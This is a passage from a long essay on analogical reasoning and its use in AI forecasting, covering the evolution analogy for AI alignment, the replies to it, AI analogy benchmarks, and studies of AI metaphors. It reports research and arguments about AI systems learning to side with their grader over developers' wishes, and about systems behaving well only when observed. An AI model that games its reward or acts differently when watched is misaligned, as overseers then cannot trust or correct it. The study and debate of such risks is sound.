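People seem to choose inferences much as SME does. Catherine Clement and Gentner tested this in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (1989; journal article 1991), using invented creatures and machines so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. One passage described creatures called Tams, which grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies. A Tam stops using its underbelly when the minerals in one spot run out. Separately, its underbelly adapts to one kind of rock and then cannot work on another. The target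 passage described robots that gather data from planets with probes.

In the first experiment, both facts were also true of the robots. They sometimes stopped using their probes, and they could not use them on a new planet. But only one of these facts had the same cause as in the Tams' story. In one version, the robots' probes adapted to one planet, as the Tams' underbellies adapt to one rock, but the robots stopped using them because their computers overheated. Other participants read a version in which the other fact had the matching cause. Twenty-four students read both passages in each of four such pairs and chose which fact better supported the analogy. They picked the fact with the matching cause 76 times out of 96. A control group that read only the target passages showed no preference between the facts.

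In the second experiment, Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the target and asked 16 students to use the analogy to predict something new about it. The fact whose cause matched made up 53% of their predictions, and the other fact made up 12%. In a control group of 16 students who saw only the target, each fact made up 12%. This is the direct evidence for systematicity that Gentner's 1983 study lacked, because the two facts matched equally well on their own and differed only in whether their causes matched.

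In the first experiment, students who chose the fact with the wrong cause often justified their choice by claiming that the target had a matching cause, even though the passage did not mention it or even contradicted it. Someone who already finds the evolution analogy convincing could make the same mistake about AI training.

Even a careful person may find more than one coherent mapping. In the Gulf War study described earlier, *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (1992), Spellman and Holyoak gave the task to 122 students. They analyzed the answers of the 42 who matched Iraq with Germany and gave usable answers to the other questions. Most of the rest had left a match blank, usually the one for Bush. The 42 answered as follows.

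| | United States = itself | United States = Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush = Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush = Churchill | 6 | 13 |

So 34 of the 42 kept the leader and the country together. Students' match for the United States also affected their match for Saudi Arabia. Of the students who gave a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, 16 had matched the United States with itself, and 8 of them chose Britain. Another 7 had already matched the United States with Britain. None of them chose Britain again, and most chose France.

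The 76 students in the second study first read a slanted history. Fifty of them gave one usable counterpart each for Bush and his country, and 44 of those 50 chose a leader and the country he led. Some histories favored a crossed answer, such as Churchill for Bush and the United States for his country, but this made almost no difference. After those histories, 86% of answers matched a leader with his own country, compared with 89% after the others.

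Each coherent answer is a reasonable reading of the comparison, but neither is evidence that the comparison was a good guide to policy, because the students had to take the match between Saddam and Hitler as given. The same is true of the two ways of matching evolution with AI.

### Testing the evolution analogy

Gentner's three tests for an analogy are structural consistency, truth in the target and relevance to the goal. SME deals with only the first. Gentner and Markman illustrate the second with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who thought that a force from the sun moves the planets and compared this force to light. He asked whether the force could be eclipsed, as light can. He decided that it could not, and concluded from this failed inference that the force was not the same thing as sunlight.

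The AI researcher Quintin Pope applies the second test to Soares's mapping in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). ("Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the jump in capabilities.) Developers worry that a system trained in one environment will behave badly in another. Pope argues that human history contains no such case, because no modern person learned anything in the ancestral environment. A person born today starts with a fresh brain and learns throughout life in a world that already has condoms and ice cream. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently.

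Pope also disputes the jump itself. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. That is about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals death erases everything learned. If human culture passes on even one part in 10,000, then

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000,

so culture gathers information roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. On this account human abilities took off because culture removed a bottleneck. AI developers do not run a learner for a billion steps, delete it and then adjust its design by one step, so they have no similar bottleneck to remove. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very fast, for instance by doing AI research, but expects this to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

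He thinks learning within a human lifetime is a more informative base. A simple point count, meant only as an illustration, shows why. It gives a base one point for each first-order relation it shares with Soares's picture of AI and two points for each causal relation they share.

| Relation in AI training, or in Soares's forecast | Evolution | Lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| A process favors what scores well | 1 | 1 |
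| That process directly causes the learner's dispositions, without building a second learner in between | 0 | 2 |
| The learner takes its dispositions from old conditions into new ones, and they cause its behavior there | 0 | 2 |
| A great gain in ability causes new options, which separate the dispositions from the original objective | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** |

The third relation decides the result, since the two bases tie at 3 without it. It is also the one Pope says evolution lacks. Lifetime learning does not fit it perfectly, because a person keeps learning in new conditions, whereas developers often stop changing a model before they release it.

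The same fact can support opposite conclusions depending on the base chosen for the analogy. Soares points out that people who understand genetic fitness don't want to rewire their brains to stop enjoying good meals. If evolution corresponds to training, this is a failure, because humans never adopted the objective that shaped them. It is mildly reassuring if training corresponds to lifetime learning instead, because people still want what their rewards taught them to want as their understanding grows.

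But Soares cares most about the fourth relation, and few lifetimes contain anything like it. Lifetime learning is the better base for asking how training shapes an AI's goals, but it is little help in asking what happens after an enormous gain in ability, and the third test counts against it for that question.

### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since almost any past case has some mechanism that does not apply directly to AI. He also notes that fitness constrains culture, but not enough to keep culture serving fitness. The first objection seems too strong. A past case can suggest what to look for even if its mechanism differs, but a causal inference requires the cause to carry over. A commenter on the same post illustrates this.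 If trained agents do what they are trained to do, ancestral and modern humans would still behave differently, because they trained on different data, while an AI would be fairly safe. The difference in human behavior therefore cannot show that this benign hypothesis is false.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a better reply in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons, so he changes the base. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built human brains 100,000 years ago. She gave them a learning algorithm and innate drives, tested them in Africa, and left. A person's lifetime learning now corresponds to AI training, as Pope wanted. But people also come up with ideas, keep the ones that work, and build on them, which changes their surroundings. When Ev returns, she finds video games and hormonal birth control,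 which she never planned for.

This restores the fourth relation without relying on natural selection. The learners themselves create the new conditions, so an AI that made discoveries on its own could create them too. Soares had already given a reason to expect such an AI's abilities to hold up better under such conditions than its alignment. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's objectives toward those of its developers.

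The revised analogy also has weak points. Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and correct them, and Byrnes agrees that this matters a great deal. The outcome in the base is also open to dispute. Byrnes summarizes Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as arguing that humans have not gone extinct and most still want children, so Ev might be fairly pleased. Pope's objection defeats the use of human evolution as evidence that alignment will fail to generalize, but Byrnes's version still gives a good reason to study AI systems that learn and discover things without close supervision.

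### Evidence from AI systems

Experiments on AI can test parts of the inference directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. The run included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader.

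This experiment separates the score from the developers' wishes, which Soares's mapping treats as one thing. It is evidence, from one model and one run, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader. But it doesn't closely match Soares's human story, in which people ignore fitness and follow their drives, because siding with the grader is more like caring about fitness itself. Lifetime learning is a closer parallel, since people sometimes pursue a reward at the expense of its original purpose.

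The experiment also does not show what happens after a sudden gain in ability, because it compares only stages of a single run. A closer test would give a system the same training in good behavior, raise its abilities sharply by other means, and then observe it in situations its training did not cover.

Ordinary progress provides only weak evidence either way. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and expects no pair of them to interfere badly. Those advances were mostly improvements in efficiency, so even if he is right about all of them, a much larger jump could turn out differently. Soares wrote in advance that a model's skill at answering moral questions would not reassure him. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably see little to change their minds until it is too late.

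### Can language models map relations?

If AI systems can map relations, people could use them to check comparisons like this one. Early results conflicted. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, performed quite well compared with people on a range of analogy problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then gave people, GPT-3 and GPT-4 similar problems that were not in the models' training data, and the models did much worse than the people. This was good reason to suspect the models had relied on familiar examples, but both are now several generations old.

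Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, have since risen sharply. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks are interactive, the best models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. According to the ARC Prize results Mowshowitz quotes, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

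The grid puzzles resemble Copycat's letter strings in that the solver must find a relation that several examples share and apply it to a new case. The rise from 3% to 95.8% is therefore strong evidence that AI can now do this kind of mapping, but weaker evidence about how it does so. Gentner and Forbus wrote in 2025 that it was an open question whether generative AI could process analogies without a separate system for handling symbols. Their symbolic program, which uses SME to compare shapes, scored at the 61st percentile for people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test with similar puzzles. Very different methods can evidently succeed at such tasks.

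ARC-AGI-2 also leaves out much of what people do with analogies. The solver does not have to retrieve a base, because the examples are on the page. Both sides of the comparison are colored grids, so the solver never has to carry an idea between fields as distant as biology and computing. Each puzzle has a correct answer that follows from its rule, whereas the inference from evolution to AI could be consistent and still be false. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model would notice that a cause is missing from the target, or invent one, as some of Clement and Gentner's students did.

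## Using comparisons in forecasts and debates about advanced AI

A comparison that passes every check still rests on one past case, and a forecaster can often find another that turned out differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency once approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relying on a comparison with Milford Haven, a British port. Officials thought Milford Haven was the most similar site and examined no others. But it had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

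Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, suspect that people usually search until they find an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure to prevent this, which Green and Armstrong's 2004 draft sets out in five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, if possible with a list of outcomes that might occur.
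2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the analogy the expert rated highest.

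One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telephone company, rated a bank takeover at 8 for similarity, a merger of government agencies at 4 and a merger of two facilities at 3. The forecast, based on the bank takeover, was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, with three to six possible outcomes each.

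| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket deal | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Water dispute between states | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
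| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

The averages cover 106 unaided forecasts and 97 structured ones. Two conflicts, over athletes' pay and over water, account for most of the improvement. Without them, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 5. Accuracy reached 60% when experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

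Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods entirely at random. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts had tried the analogy method but could not think of an analogy. These forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so reclassifying them did not exaggerate the gap between the methods. But it means the 46% accuracy figure covers only experts who thought of an analogy. Including everyone asked to use the method lowers the figure to roughly 42%.

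The fixed rule seems to have helped. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

These gains may not carry over to AI. Many experts have been through a pay dispute, which ends within months in one of a few ways, but nobody has been through the arrival of machines more capable than people. The past technologies that forecasters might use are also few and famous, so five experts may supply the same three cases and already know which conclusion each one supports.

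### A worked example: binding limits on AI

Suppose the question is whether the leading states will agree to legally binding limits on the most capable AI systems within ten years. The ratings below are invented to illustrate the method. Surface likeness here means similarity in features such as software, private companies and ordinary users. Causal likeness means similarity in the reasons states have to accept or refuse a limit. One reason to accept a limit on AI is that a system that escaped control could harm the country that built it. The reasons to refuse are that each state fears its rival will get ahead, cheating is hard to detect, and the technology has large civilian benefits.

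| Past case | Binding limits? | Surface likeness | Causal likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | No | 3 | 6 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes, without inspections | 2 | 7 |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| The internet | No limits on capability | 9 | 3 |

Biological weapons get the highest causal rating because germs can infect the side that releases them, laboratories are easy to hide, and the same research produces vaccines. The missiles score lower because they had no civilian use.

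*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews explanations of why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 but the Non-Proliferation Treaty was agreed in 1968. Under the Baruch Plan, proposed by the United States, an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one account because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Hinton's argument that a shared danger makes agreement possible therefore fits the treaty better than the Baruch Plan.

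Green and Armstrong's rule bases the forecast on the highest-rated case. On the surface ratings that case is the internet, so the forecast is no binding limits. On the causal ratings it is biological weapons, so the forecast is a treaty that is hard to enforce. But this second forecast is fragile. A forecaster who thinks fear of a rival's lead matters most might raise the 1946 case from 6 to 8, which would change the forecast back to no binding limits.

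Adding up the ratings for each outcome is more stable. The "yes" cases have 7 of the 19 surface points (37%) and 16 of the 25 causal points (64%), and raising the 1946 case to 8 only reduces the second figure to 59%. But a more stable method may not be more accurate, since Green and Armstrong pooled analogies in four ways and accuracy was only 39% or 40%.

The 64% figure is also not a good estimate of the probability, since four of the five cases are on the list because diplomats tried to limit them. Adding steam engines and electricity, which no treaty capped, at 3 causal points each would lower the figure to 52%.

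### Which past technologies belong in the class?

A forecaster with enough similar past cases can use them as a reference class and count how often each outcome occurred. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team expected to need 18 to 30 months to design a school curriculum. Kahneman asked an experienced member about similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up and none had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The reference class was useful because nobody doubted that the projects were alike, whereas people disagree about which technologies are like AI.

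In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but slow. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effect on society. Companies have to turn the capability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

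According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. Factories had to rebuild their production lines to benefit from electricity.

The choice of reference class matters even when AI is compared only with ordinary inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one, with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, which lead to many further inventions. Forecasters will expect a temporary boost from AI if they class it with the light bulb, but a slow start and a much longer effect if they class it with steam.

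*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the class. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, with each improvement speeding up the next. In the previous section's terms, the objection is that the base lacks a cause. A steam engine could not design a better steam engine or plan the factory around it, while an AI system might do the equivalent of both. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, in regulation and institutions, so a better design will not remove them.

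Skeptics also complain that "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any historical evidence, since one can always imagine a system clever enough to get around the obstacle. This complaint is fair when someone merely asserts that AI is different, but weaker when they name the obstacle and explain how AI would remove it. No past invention could do research, so history contains no direct evidence about the effects of an invention that can.

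The two sides now partly agree on what would settle their disagreement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls AI transformative but argues that human and organizational change will determine how fast the transformation happens.

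Evidence from 2026 supports each side on different steps in the chain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That supports the view that AI is starting to speed up its own development. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This fits slow diffusion, but it is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's view, because the Project expects the great change to come later.

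Narayanan and Kapoor also made a more testable prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They thought good forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. We would expect a tie if both teams were near the limit, so the prediction about teams still stands, though it will fail if the bots pull clearly ahead.

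### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Most people who compare AI with something are trying to persuade, not to estimate a frequency. In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that they often choose a comparison for the image it evokes. He gave the example of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who on a podcast compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Either animal may be charming when young and still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen those animals instead of a golden retriever.

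He accepted that the chimpanzee shows that a well-raised creature *could* turn out dangerous, but he objected to treating it as evidence that AI probably will. He made the same objection to using human evolution as the comparison instead of learning within a lifetime, a choice Pope also disputes.

Barnett distinguished between using an analogy to explain a new idea, to put a picture in someone's head, and to give one example from a reference class. He thought the first two uses generally made poor arguments, though they might be helpful as explanations. He thought the third was weak until someone had looked for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke the wrong image. He would prefer people to argue about AI directly, from detailed models.

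Some of his readers answered that direct arguments have the same weakness. Barnett expected people to shape AI systems and gradually absorb them into society, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. But deciding which trends will continue also takes judgment, and he did not spell out a model that would justify his. With an analogy, the listener can at least see where the judgment came from. Others argued that analogies help people quickly find where they disagree, and that critics should ask whether the particular point carries over instead of ruling out comparisons to certain animals. Even a comparison between a mattress and a language model could make a valid point, though the two have little in common.

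The most useful suggestion was to pair each analogy with a rival and explain which is closer. Doing this with Barnett's chimpanzee and golden retriever reveals a causal difference. People bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, but nobody bred chimpanzees for it, and a kind upbringing does not replace that history. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether training an AI system is more like breeding or upbringing. Training shapes an AI's dispositions directly, which supports the dog comparison. But developers can select only for behavior they observe, and a system might behave well only when observed, a possibility neither comparison captures. Barnett is right that the chimpanzee comparison alone does not show that AI is likely to be dangerous, and the same caution applies to inferring safety from the golden retriever.

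### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz defends a more modest use of analogy. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, and found that many of them did not depend on a close likeness between the two technologies. Some borrow concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts nuclear deterrence to a world in which rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. Some draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan. Others use the plan to show that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology, which makes bold proposals for AI easier to raise.

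Comparisons can still supply concepts and widen the imagination when the cases differ greatly, because neither use is a prediction. Warnings depend more on similarity between the cases than Hatz's account suggests. One of the works she reviews notes that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, and concludes that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. That follows only if AI secrets would leak for similar reasons. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample may favor people who found the comparison useful.

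### Do metaphors change minds?

In September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms distort people's understanding of AI and misdirect public concern. Barnett also thinks that analogies give people false impressions. Both claims are causal, but much of the available evidence is only correlational.

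In the largest survey, *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and analyzed nearly 12,000 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. The most common answers were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each). Metaphors that made AI seem human became 34% more common over the period.

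People whose metaphors made AI seem warm or competent tended to trust it more. Demographics and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed raised this to 21%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these results cannot show that metaphors produce trust. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, people thought the models might have.

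A larger experiment found little effect of wording on opinions about policy and society. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed responses from 815 Americans who answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Four of the packets described either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

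Hou and colleagues compared the changes in opinion using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The measures included who is to blame for harm, whether people will lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against an effect that builds up over years of headlines.

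The 97 people who read the fifth packet, a warning of catastrophe, came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain because the questions about it were different before and after reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their minds about people losing control of AI.

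So reading about AI can change opinions within an hour, and what a text claims seems to matter more than whether its verbs make AI sound human. But the finding about verbs such as "think" may not apply to an analogy that carries its own causal story. The catastrophe packet compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but it also argued directly about risk, so the experiment cannot show whether the comparison persuaded anyone.
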